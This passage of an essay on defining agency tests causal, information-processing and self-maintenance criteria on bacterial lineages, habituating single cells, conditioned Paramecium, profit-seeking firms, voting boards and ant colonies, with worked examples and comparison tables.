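Kenton and colleagues reach a similar result for software that learns from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, which no longer changes. The bacterium is like the trained policy, so by analogy the agent is the lineage together with the selection acting on it. Selection alone is a poor candidate because it changes the lineage's policy but does not carry it out.

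This verdict is uncomfortable because the ordinary cells in the chamber never stop climbing, and the lineage "changes its policy" only in the sense that other cells come to outnumber them. If no suitable mutant appears in time, the lineage dies out. Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes that an agent always chooses the best policy available, but selection often fails to find it. Okasha's scepticism about treating natural selection as an agent also applies here. But the verdict fits the glycerol experiment, in which selection did the optimising.

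### How long does the system have?

Whether behaviour changes depends on how long the experimenter waits. Nothing in the chamber adapts within an hour, but the lineage adapts over a week. Even a person fails the test if it is short enough. Someone whose steering wheel suddenly works in reverse will turn the wrong way at first and learn to compensate later.

The problem gets worse if a policy is defined to cover a system's complete history, because a person's way of learning is then part of one fixed policy and nobody ever counts as adapting. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by treating the trials in which the mouse learns as separate from the policy it ends up with, so someone has to decide where learning stops and behaviour starts.

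The experimenter's choice of timescale isn't entirely arbitrary, because the system's lifespan limits it. A bacterium that divides every hour can't itself adapt over 60 hours. If a single cell doesn't adapt on any timescale within its lifespan, choosing a longer one can't make it an agent.

Other choices are harder to avoid. Baltieri notes that the experimenter must choose the variables in advance, that real-world interventions are difficult, and that it is unclear whether such methods are independent of the observer. Kenton and colleagues accept the point about variables. If a model leaves out the true goal but includes its causes, their method labels the causes as goals. It would therefore label food as the lineage's goal if the model included food but not descendants.

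### Cells that stop responding

Some single cells change their behaviour within their lifetimes. *Stentor coeruleus*, a relative of the species that Jennings studied, contracts into a ball when something jolts it, but gradually stops contracting if the jolts continue. This decrease in response to a repeated stimulus is called habituation. A habituated cell still contracts at a stronger jolt, so it is not simply exhausted.

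*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports an experiment that tested 100 cells at each of 12 combinations of timing. Each cell received 60 taps, a rest, and 60 more taps. When the taps were a minute apart and the rest lasted an hour, a typical cell's chance of contracting fell halfway after about 11 taps in the first series and after 36 per cent fewer in the second.

After the hour's rest, cells had regained only about 70 per cent of their initial responsiveness, so the faster decline in the second series might have been left over from the first. To check this, the researchers compared how quickly the chance of contracting was falling at points where that chance was the same in both series. The speeds differed in all 12 conditions, which suggests that the cell has a second memory that affects how quickly it habituates again.

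The chemistry of habituation in *Stentor* partly resembles that in animals. Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* describes evidence that *Stentor* uses calcium signals and CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons also use. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein production made the cells habituate faster, which is the opposite of their effect in animals.

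Habituation is useful because, as *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out, a contracted *Stentor* can't feed. But the cell seems to habituate because the taps are repeated, rather than because it learns that contracting isn't worthwhile. Cells that were more likely to contract at the start did not habituate any faster (the correlation was 0.07), and Wood had found in 1969 that habituation depends on the number of taps a cell receives, not the number of times it contracts.

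In a direct test, an experimenter could expose each cell in one group to something harmful whenever it stayed extended after a tap. A second group would get the same harmful events at the same times, whatever those cells did. Only a difference between the groups would show that the consequences of a cell's own behaviour mattered.

Slime moulds habituate too. Reid describes an experiment in which *Physarum* had to cross a bridge containing quinine, which repels it, to reach food. Over five days the moulds' aversion decreased. Moulds that had become used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those used to caffeine still avoided quinine, which rules out fatigue. The learned response persisted after a mould fused with another from the same clone.

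The mould experiment is more promising for the causal definition because crossing the bridge had a consequence, namely food. But the mould might have habituated to quinine even if crossing had not led to food. To find out, researchers would need to compare moulds that reached food by crossing with moulds that received the same quinine and food without having to cross.

### A reversal that cells failed

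Older experiments came closer to testing this. In 1940 a psychologist named French put *Paramecium*, another single-celled pond organism, into a narrow tube from which it could escape by swimming downwards. Over repeated trials the cells escaped faster, as if they had learned which action let them out.

Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, describe a similar experiment that Hinkle and Wood ran with *Stentor* in 1994. The cells also swam downwards more often as the trials went on, even when the experimenters reversed the consequence of swimming down by putting the exit at the top.

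This experiment comes closest to running the reversed-consequences test on a single cell, and the cells failed it. One experiment on one species can't rule out that some cells would pass, but it shows why improvement over time is poor evidence of learning from consequences unless someone also tries reversing the consequences.

### The disputed conditioning of *Paramecium*

The strongest claims for learning in single cells concern Pavlovian conditioning, in which an organism starts to respond to a neutral event because it reliably precedes something good or bad. In experiments published from 1952, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into a culture of *Paramecium*, coating it with bacteria, their food, on every third training trial. After training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before. Neither an untrained group nor a group exposed only to clean wires showed this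 change.

Gelber found that cells did not approach the wire in the dark, so they probably used light to detect it. Cells still responded three hours after training if the trials had been well spaced, but not if the trials had been close together. In later work the response lasted up to 12 hours.

Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the wire left bacteria in the water and the cells simply gathered where the food was. Samples from near the wire did contain many bacteria. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated the experiment and saw the same behaviour, but it disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously before a final test.

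Gershman and colleagues argue instead that the stirring spread bacteria through the culture, so the wire no longer predicted food, and that animals also lose a conditioned response when food becomes just as common without the signal. This may be right, but leftover bacteria would produce the same result, so the stirring experiment doesn't support Gelber's claim. Gershman and colleagues conclude that her work demonstrated conditioning convincingly, despite its limitations. That seems too strong while leftover food could still explain her results. The review *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* is more sceptical and warns that many studies in this field lack proper controls.

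Better evidence comes from an experiment without food. Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, paired a loudspeaker vibration with an electric shock. At first the cells jerked backwards only at the shock, but they increasingly did so during the vibration that came before it. Control cells that received the two stimuli separately showed no sustained increase.

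Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* adds that the response lasted at least 24 hours, faded when the tone was repeated without a shock, and returned with retraining. The cells also seemed to distinguish a 300-hertz tone from a 500-hertz one. However, other attempts to condition such cells with shocks or heat have failed. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that Hennessey and colleagues did not rule out explanations such as pseudo-conditioning, in which shocks make a cell more reactive to everything. The control cells also received shocks, which counts against the simplest version of this objection.

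*Stentor* may show something similar. The science site Refractor describes a 2026 Harvard experiment in which researchers gave cells a weak tap, then a strong one a second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. The cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, though this effect later faded. Samuel Gershman, who also led the 2021 review, told Refractor that earlier evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial.

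Even undisputed conditioning would not settle whether these cells are agents on the causal definition. In the experiments with paired shocks and paired taps, the second stimulus follows the first whatever the cell does, so a cell can learn that one predicts the other without learning what its own actions bring about. Gelber's experiment comes closer to testing the definition because a cell had to reach the wire to feed there, but it would need a comparison group that received as much food at the same times without having to approach anything.

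### Rules that change themselves

Kagan and colleagues' three classes of information processing also concern change, but only inside a system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* gives an equation for each class, with *I* as the input and *R* as the response:

| Class | Equation | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| I | *R*(*t*) = α(*t*) *I*(*t*) + noise | The strength of the response, α, but not because of the input |
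| II | *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + noise | An internal state that carries memory, but not the rule *T* |
| III | *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + noise, with *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ) | The rule itself, in response to the system's past activity |

In Class I, anyone who knows α can work out the input from the response, apart from the noise. Systems in the other two classes can transform the input irreversibly. Only Class III systems can be agents on this proposal, so whether *E. coli* can be one depends on whether its methyl groups count as memory or as a change in the rule.

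One of Kagan and colleagues' examples supports putting the cell in Class II. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. Its response to a given voltage changes over time, yet they put it in Class II because the law governing its resistance stays the same. The chemistry of methylation also stays the same.

Their example of a Class III system supports the other answer. It is a simulated memristor with extra parts that imitate the way biological receptors adapt. The device adds an adjustable offset *b* to its input, and the offset changes according to

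d*b*/d*t* = γ(η* − η̄)

Here η̄ is a running average of the device's internal state, η* is its target value, and γ sets how fast the offset changes. The offset rises when the average is below the target and falls when it is above. Methylation regulates CheA's activity in much the same way.

The second comparison is closer, so by Kagan and colleagues' examples *E. coli* belongs in Class III. But γ and η* never change, so an observer can describe the adaptive device, like any Class III system, as following one fixed rule. In practice, the two devices are distinct because the offset changes much more slowly than the internal state it regulates. Similarly, methylation in *E. coli* is much slower than the response of its motors. Methylation therefore changes the rule for a stimulus lasting half a second, but is part of the rule over a minute.

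A bacterium can belong to Class III and still fail the causal definition of agency. Kagan and colleagues distinguish this kind of adaptation from learning, in which goals or rewards guide the change. In their equation, the next rule depends on the system's own response *R*, but there is no term for that response's consequences. In the chamber where the attractant leads to starvation, methylation would follow CheA's activity exactly as it does in a pond.

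### Behaving like an optimiser and being built as one

In an online discussion of agency, one participant was unsure whether *E. coli* differs in kind from a human. The participant thought that the cell's behaviour can fairly be modelled as a search for good actions, but that the cell is not built that way. How the cell works seemed more important to the participant than how it behaves, though they thought researchers were much closer to a definition based on behaviour. A second participant thought the difference was that a human's model of the world includes an explicit model of the human.

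The reversed-consequences test relies only on behaviour, but it uses conditions in which a system that weighs the results of its actions should behave differently from one that doesn't. In an ordinary pond, a cell that weighed results might swim just as *E. coli* does. In the chamber, where the consequences are reversed, it would learn to leave the attractant, while *E. coli*, as far as anyone knows, would keep swimming towards it.

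Passing the test reveals less about how a system works. Given enough time and a suitable mutant, the lineage passes because some of its cells leave more descendants than others. No part of it considers actions or represents what they would lead to, so Miehling and colleagues' extra condition would exclude it. On their definition, the chamber would contain no agent.

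## Do organisations pass the tests that cells pass?

A lineage of bacteria can adapt to new consequences although no part of it considers what to do. A company is made up of people, who do consider what to do and are themselves agents. The question is whether the company is an agent too, or whether "the company decided" is only a short way of describing what its staff did. An ant colony lies between a bacterial lineage and a company, because an ant can act alone but usually knows little about the colony's situation.

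### Do firms maximise profit?

Economists often treat a firm as an agent whose reward is profit. Managers rarely know enough about costs and demand to maximise profit deliberately, but competition might make firms behave as if they did. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman compared firms to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he had solved the equations of motion. Firms that fall far short of maximum profit tend to close, so Friedman expected the survivors to behave like maximisers.

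Alchian's argument supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman's. A firm needs only enough profit to stay open, just as a traveller needs only enough petrol to continue.

Firms that don't maximise expected profits can even be more likely to survive. Suppose bold firms earn 10 a year and have a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, while cautious firms earn 6 and have a 1 per cent chance. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bold firm's expected profits are worth about 69 and a cautious firm's about 55, so a firm that maximised expected profits would be bold. But after 50 years about 60 per cent of the cautious firms are still open, compared with only 8 per cent of the bold ones.

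The economist Sidney Winter argued in the 1960s that selection can improve firms only if whatever made a firm profitable this year continues next year. Bacteria inherit genes, whereas firms have only habits and rules, which managers can change.

Herbert Simon, who studied how administrators make decisions, thought that organisations set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it, rather than looking for the best one. He called this "satisficing". Richard Cyert and James March developed the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which describes a firm as a coalition with separate targets for sales, stock, profit and so on. The firm attends to these targets one at a time, so it may never have to resolve the conflicts between them, and it looks for alternatives mainly when it misses a target.

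Cyert and March tested their approach on a department store. For ordinary goods, one department divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $12 sold for $19.95. Their model predicted 188 of 197 such prices to the cent.

In Orseau and colleagues' terms, the device description is better here, since nobody could predict a price of $19.95 just from knowing that the store wants profit. But the rule predicts prices only while the store keeps using it. If customers stopped buying, the managers could mark the goods down or replace the rule. A company paid for each tonne of waste it collects will usually change what it does if the customer starts paying for each tonne it prevents instead. As far as anyone knows, *E. coli* cannot make such a change within its own lifetime, but a company can, without other companies having to replace it.

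### Ants, colonies and a decoy

Consistent choice is easier to test in ants than in firms. When a nest becomes unusable, a colony of *Temnothorax* ants has to agree on another. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a 2009 experiment in which colonies chose between a dark nest with a wide entrance and a brighter one with a narrow entrance. The ants like darkness, but a narrow entrance is easier to defend. The 26 colonies split about evenly, and adding a decoy, a third nest plainly worse than one of the others, made no difference.

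Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave a similar choice to isolated ants and to intact colonies. After visiting an unattractive decoy, isolated ants switched their preference between the two original nests. Colonies had the same preference whether or not the decoy was there. Isolated ants therefore failed this kind of test, as a slime mould did.

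The colony may be consistent because each ant has to do so little. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models scouts that accept a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keep searching. A scout that accepts a nest recruits others to it. Only 11 of 20 ants that had visited both a better and a worse nest went back to the better one, which is little evidence that they were comparing the two.

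Suppose ant scouts come across every nest equally often, and accept nests A and B on half their visits to each and a decoy nest on a tenth. Without the decoy, half the scouts recruit to A and half to B. With it, about 45 per cent recruit to each of A and B, and 9 per cent to the decoy, which draws scouts equally from both. As *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* points out, an ant colony can choose well between nests even if its members never compare them.

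Science News reports that when researchers offered ants eight nests, half of them good, lone ants chose a good one only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Colonies did better, and each of their ants visited only one or two nests, whereas a lone ant has to inspect them all. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, explain that a lone ant weighs the options against each other, while a colony assesses them in parallel. Consistent with this, *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites a finding that lone ants take longer to move when two nests are similar, whereas colonies take less time.

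Single ants choose better than colonies when the choice is easy, according to National Geographic's *Madness of crowds*. This may be because recruitment can amplify an early mistake that a single ant would correct. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* adds that one worker can make the whole decision if it can reach every option in time, although it is more prone to systematic errors than a colony.

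These results show that a colony can have a stable preference that its members lack. Consistency alone doesn't establish that the colony is an agent, because things that aren't agents, such as rocks, are also consistent.

### When majority views contradict each other

A company has to keep many views consistent, and voting doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose three directors agree that they should build a factory only if demand will rise and the factory can open in time.

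| Director | Will demand rise? | Can it open in time? | Should we build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for building the factory and a majority still votes against building it. If the directors were equally likely to answer yes or no to each of the first two questions, this would happen in 6 of 64 cases.

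The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third. It then builds the factory, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If it votes only on the third question, it doesn't build, but it has no agreed reason to give its shareholders.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions linked like these, no procedure can always give a group complete and consistent views while meeting three conditions: it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats all members alike, and settles every question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. In practice, groups usually give up the last condition. Some of a group's views then depend on its other views, and may differ from what most members think.

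In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit use this result to argue that groups can be agents in their own right. Nobody can work out the board's view of the factory by counting its members' views. The board's earlier decisions also matter. If it told its bank last month that demand would rise, it has to stand by that forecast or openly withdraw it, even if the directors have since changed their minds.

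Even a simple collection can have a state that none of its parts has. Three thermometers that read 19, 20 and 24 degrees, for example, have an average of 21, which none of them shows. List and Pettit also set a low threshold for agency. They require states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act on the difference, and they accept that a small robot that stands fallen cylinders upright can qualify. The voting argument therefore doesn't settle whether the board is an agent, but it shows that if the board is one, its views are more than a summary of its members' views. Unlike the thermometers, the directors can also notice when two of the board's views conflict and act on the conflict.

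The board's forecast is a clear case of representation, which was hard to find in a bacterium. The forecast can be false for a year before the company loses any money. One objection is that it has meaning only because people can read it, like the numbers on a speedometer. But the people who read the forecast and act on it are part of the company, whereas a driver is not part of the speedometer.

States face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Most voters may favour lower taxes, most may favour unchanged spending, and most may favour a smaller deficit. The government has to adopt a single budget, so unless the economy grows enough to pay for all three, its policy will go against a majority on at least one of them.

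### Where does a company end?

Members can leave a company, and most of them also belong to other groups. An accountant may also be a parent, whose worry about a sick child affects both the company's books and the family's plans. The worry therefore seems to be inside both the company and the family. This overlap is awkward for the free energy principle, which requires a Markov blanket to make a system's inside independent of its outside.

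An observer could put the accountant in the blanket. The company's interior and the family might then be independent, given the accountant's state of mind. But nearly every employee has a life outside work, so the blanket would have to contain almost the whole staff, leaving little inside except files and machines. Krakauer and colleagues' scores would not show where the boundary lies either.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided the problem by treating an organisation as a chain of decisions, each building on earlier ones. The staff are then part of the organisation's environment, much as food is part of a bacterium's. This gives a company a clearer boundary, but it excludes the people who do all its work.

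Surprisal is also a poor standard of success for a company. For a start-up that has lost money every year, the most probable state is losing money again.

Organisations do better on self-maintenance. Sales pay wages, wages keep the staff, the staff make goods, and the goods bring in sales. Each process supports another and would stop without the rest, so a company meets the wording of Barandiaran and colleagues' condition for individuality, as a robot vacuum cleaner seemed to. It also draws part of its own boundary by hiring and dismissing people. But it relies on courts to enforce its contracts, and it hires adults whom families and schools have raised, so it fails any test that requires an agent to produce its own parts.

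An ant colony passes even the stricter version. Its queen lays the eggs, its workers raise them, and the ants recognise one another by scent and attack strangers. A state does better than a company because it decides who its citizens are and guards its own border, although it doesn't make them.

A company's norm might be staying solvent, but some companies are meant to be temporary. Film producers often set up a company to make one film and wind it up afterwards. Like a salmon that dies after spawning, such a company doesn't succeed by lasting.

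### Does the whole do better than its parts?

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, measures the agency of a whole without giving it a goal. Watson takes the goals of the parts as given and checks whether the parts can meet them better with their current organisation than with their previous one.

Parts are "frustrated" when the links between them prevent all their preferences from being met. Suppose a company has four departments, grouped in two pairs, and each department uses software A or B. Matching software has a weight of 3 for departments in the same pair and 1 for departments in different pairs. If one pair uses A and the other uses B, there are four mismatches between the pairs, so the total frustration is 4. A department that switched alone would gain two matches worth 1 each but lose the match with its partner, worth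 3. No department switches, although frustration would be zero if all four used A.

To escape, the departments have to accept a temporary loss. If one of them switches, frustration rises from 4 to 5, and if its partner follows, it falls to zero. Watson compares this to delayed gratification and treats it as a sign of goal-directed behaviour. We can write the whole's advantage as

*G* = *F*(*x*₁) − *F*(*x*₂)

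where *x*₁ is the arrangement the parts settle into with their old relationships, *x*₂ is the one they settle into with their new relationships, and *F* is the frustration. *F* uses the original weights both times, so the parts can't improve the score by changing what they want. Here *G* is 4 if the new relationships get the departments out of the split.

Watson also explains how suitable relationships could develop without a designer. Occasional shocks scramble the arrangement, the parts settle again, and links between parts that often agree grow stronger. In the example, if the department with the most to gain always moves first, 14 of the 16 possible starting arrangements end with everyone using the same software, so links between the pairs strengthen as well as links within them. Once the weights reach, say, 7 within pairs and 4 between them, a department caught in the split switches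 because it gains 8 and loses 7 by doing so.

In the simulated social networks that Watson describes, each member adjusted how much attention it gave the others to serve its own interest. The members' total satisfaction sometimes fell in the short term, then rose higher than it could have with the original relationships. Simulated ecosystems behaved similarly, with selection acting only on individuals. *Biological agency* argues that feedback mechanisms evolved by natural selection explain such behaviour better than agency does. Selection may explain each species in the simulation, but nothing had selected the ecosystem as a whole. Watson accepts that the explanation is still mechanical.

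The measure resembles variational free energy, since both treat a system's organisation as information about its environment. But Watson's information reduces conflict among the parts, while Friston's makes observations less surprising. Watson allows a trace of agency even in a ball whose momentum carries it over a small bump into a lower valley. The momentum reflects something about the slope so far, but it stores only a single direction, which the ball loses whenever it turns.

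By this measure, a human body is more of an agent than its cells, because single cells don't normally form colonies of tens of trillions that survive for decades on dry land. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* suggests how the cells might come to work together. A cell under stress sends out signals that its neighbours can't easily ignore, because they use the same stress molecules. Relieving that cell's stress then relieves theirs. A company can get a similar effect by tying everyone's bonus to its overall results.

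The measure has trouble with bacteria and conscript armies. Such an army can pursue a war effectively while frustrating most of its members, so a whole may be a capable agent without serving its parts. The measure also requires the parts to have goals. Employees can say what they want, but it is unclear what would count as doing better for a protein such as CheY. If the goal of molecules is to reach equilibrium, a dead bacterium satisfies it better than a living one. Watson acknowledges that the result for a whole depends on the goals assigned to its parts, and nobody has a good reason to assign any goals to the parts of a bacterium.

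### Coalitions

Adding up what the parts want also assumes that they report it honestly. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, takes up this problem in *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), a search for one theory that would apply to agents of every size. Ngo contrasts two existing theories: expected utility maximisation, which keeps an agent's goals separate from its beliefs, and active inference, which treats both as predictions. In active inference, a goal is something the agent predicts and then acts to bring about.

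Neither utility maximisation nor active inference deals well with agents made of smaller agents whose interests conflict. If a company maximises a weighted sum of what its divisions want, each division can gain by exaggerating. Suppose project X is worth 6 to one division and 2 to another, while project Y is worth 3 and 4. With equal weights, X has the higher total, 8 against 7, but the second division can get Y by claiming that it is worth 10. Active inference can describe a hierarchy of parts that predict one another, but it offers less guidance on how those parts should bargain.

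Ngo proposes "coalitional agency", in which an ideal agent is a coalition of smaller agents, and the procedure for making decisions gives them reason to be honest. Cyert and March had already called the firm a coalition, but they were describing how firms get by in practice.

Members of an organisation can sometimes gain by misreporting their views. In the vote on the factory, Ben could get the result he wants by pretending to doubt that demand will rise, because the board would then reject the first premise. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when members rank three or more possible outcomes, any voting rule that doesn't make one member a dictator sometimes rewards a false ranking. Payments between members can help, but they create other problems. Coalitional agency is therefore a promising description of companies and states, but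 it is still incomplete. It is of little use for describing *E. coli*, because the bacterium's proteins have no interests to misreport.

### Goals, plans and actions in different places

An organisation can also divide agency by function. Acting for a goal requires a goal, knowledge of the situation, an ability to plan and a means of acting. These are hard to separate in a person, but in a listed company the law and the shareholders supply the goal, staff and outside experts provide the knowledge, the board plans, and employees carry out the plan. The division is extreme when a patient is in a coma, since the patient may still have wishes about treatment while a doctor does all the planning and acting.

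This explains how a company can act for a goal that few of its employees share. A warehouse worker needs to know which box to move, not why the company entered the Spanish market. The same feature also makes the agent's boundary harder to draw. If a company hires consultants to do its planning, an observer has to decide whether to count them as part of the agent. The consultants have their own goals, such as winning more work, which may distort the plan.

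Like a company, *E. coli* divides its work among its parts, including receptors, methyl groups and motors, but none of these parts represents the cell's goal. A company can write its goal down, but this proves little if nobody acts on it, and many companies don't follow their mission statements.

### Three descriptions of one ant colony

An ant colony has no written records, and scientists in different fields could describe its foraging differently. An economist might see a market, where a strong scent trail works like a high price and attracts workers to a rich source of food, while workers go elsewhere if the trail is weak. A biologist might call the colony a superorganism that survives and reproduces as a unit, with workers in place of cells. A cognitive scientist might see an information-processing system, with trails as its memory and the number of ants on each trail as its attention.

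All three descriptions can fit ordinary foraging, so we have to look at unusual cases to choose between them. In most species, workers leave reproduction to the queen, which makes sense for parts of an organism but would be a bad deal for traders. In some species, though, workers lay eggs that other workers eat, which looks more like a group whose members have conflicting interests than a single organism. Colonies that rely on strong trails can also keep using a poor food source after a better one appears. A well-informed market shouldn't do this, but the kind of feedback that Nicolis and colleagues modelled would produce it.

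Each description therefore makes a mistake that another avoids. Abel and colleagues could cite this to support their view that agency depends on the observer's frame. But whether workers eat one another's eggs doesn't depend on a frame, and observations like this show where each description fails.

### Companies without bacteria, and bacteria without companies

Applying the stricter definitions to a single cell, a company and an ant colony gives two opposite patterns:

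| What the definition requires | Single *E. coli* | Company | Ant colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes its policy when the consequences change | No, as far as anyone knows | Yes | Yes, in at least one case |
| It compares possible actions before taking one | No | Yes | Not known |
| It can learn new signs for the same thing | No | Yes | Probably |
| It produces its own parts and boundary | Yes | No | Yes |
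| It has evolved traits that serve one overall goal | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| It can reproduce and perform a work cycle | Yes | No | Yes |

A company meets the first three requirements (from Kenton and colleagues, Beni and Friston, and Dretske), but a bacterium does not. The reverse is true of the last three (from the strict reading of self-maintenance, Okasha, and Kauffman). A company fails Okasha's conditions because its practices spread by imitation and instruction, not by natural selection. Looser definitions, such as maximising some reward function, don't distinguish a company from a bacterium.

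A company might pass the first three tests only because the people in it would pass them alone. Ant colonies are useful here because ants are much less capable than people. Leafcutter ants feed leaves to a fungus that they farm for food. In 2008 Hubert Herz, Bert Hölldobler and Flavio Roces reported treating leaves with a chemical that harms the fungus but that the ants don't seem to detect. The ants collected the leaves at first but later refused them, and they went on refusing untreated leaves of the same plant for weeks.

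This is close to the imagined chamber in which an attractant leads *E. coli* to starve, and the colony changed its behaviour within the lifetimes of its workers. The learning probably took place in individual ants, which linked the smell of the plant with signs of a sick fungus. But the leaves harmed the fungus garden that feeds the whole colony, and an ant could avoid the plant without having carried any of those leaves.
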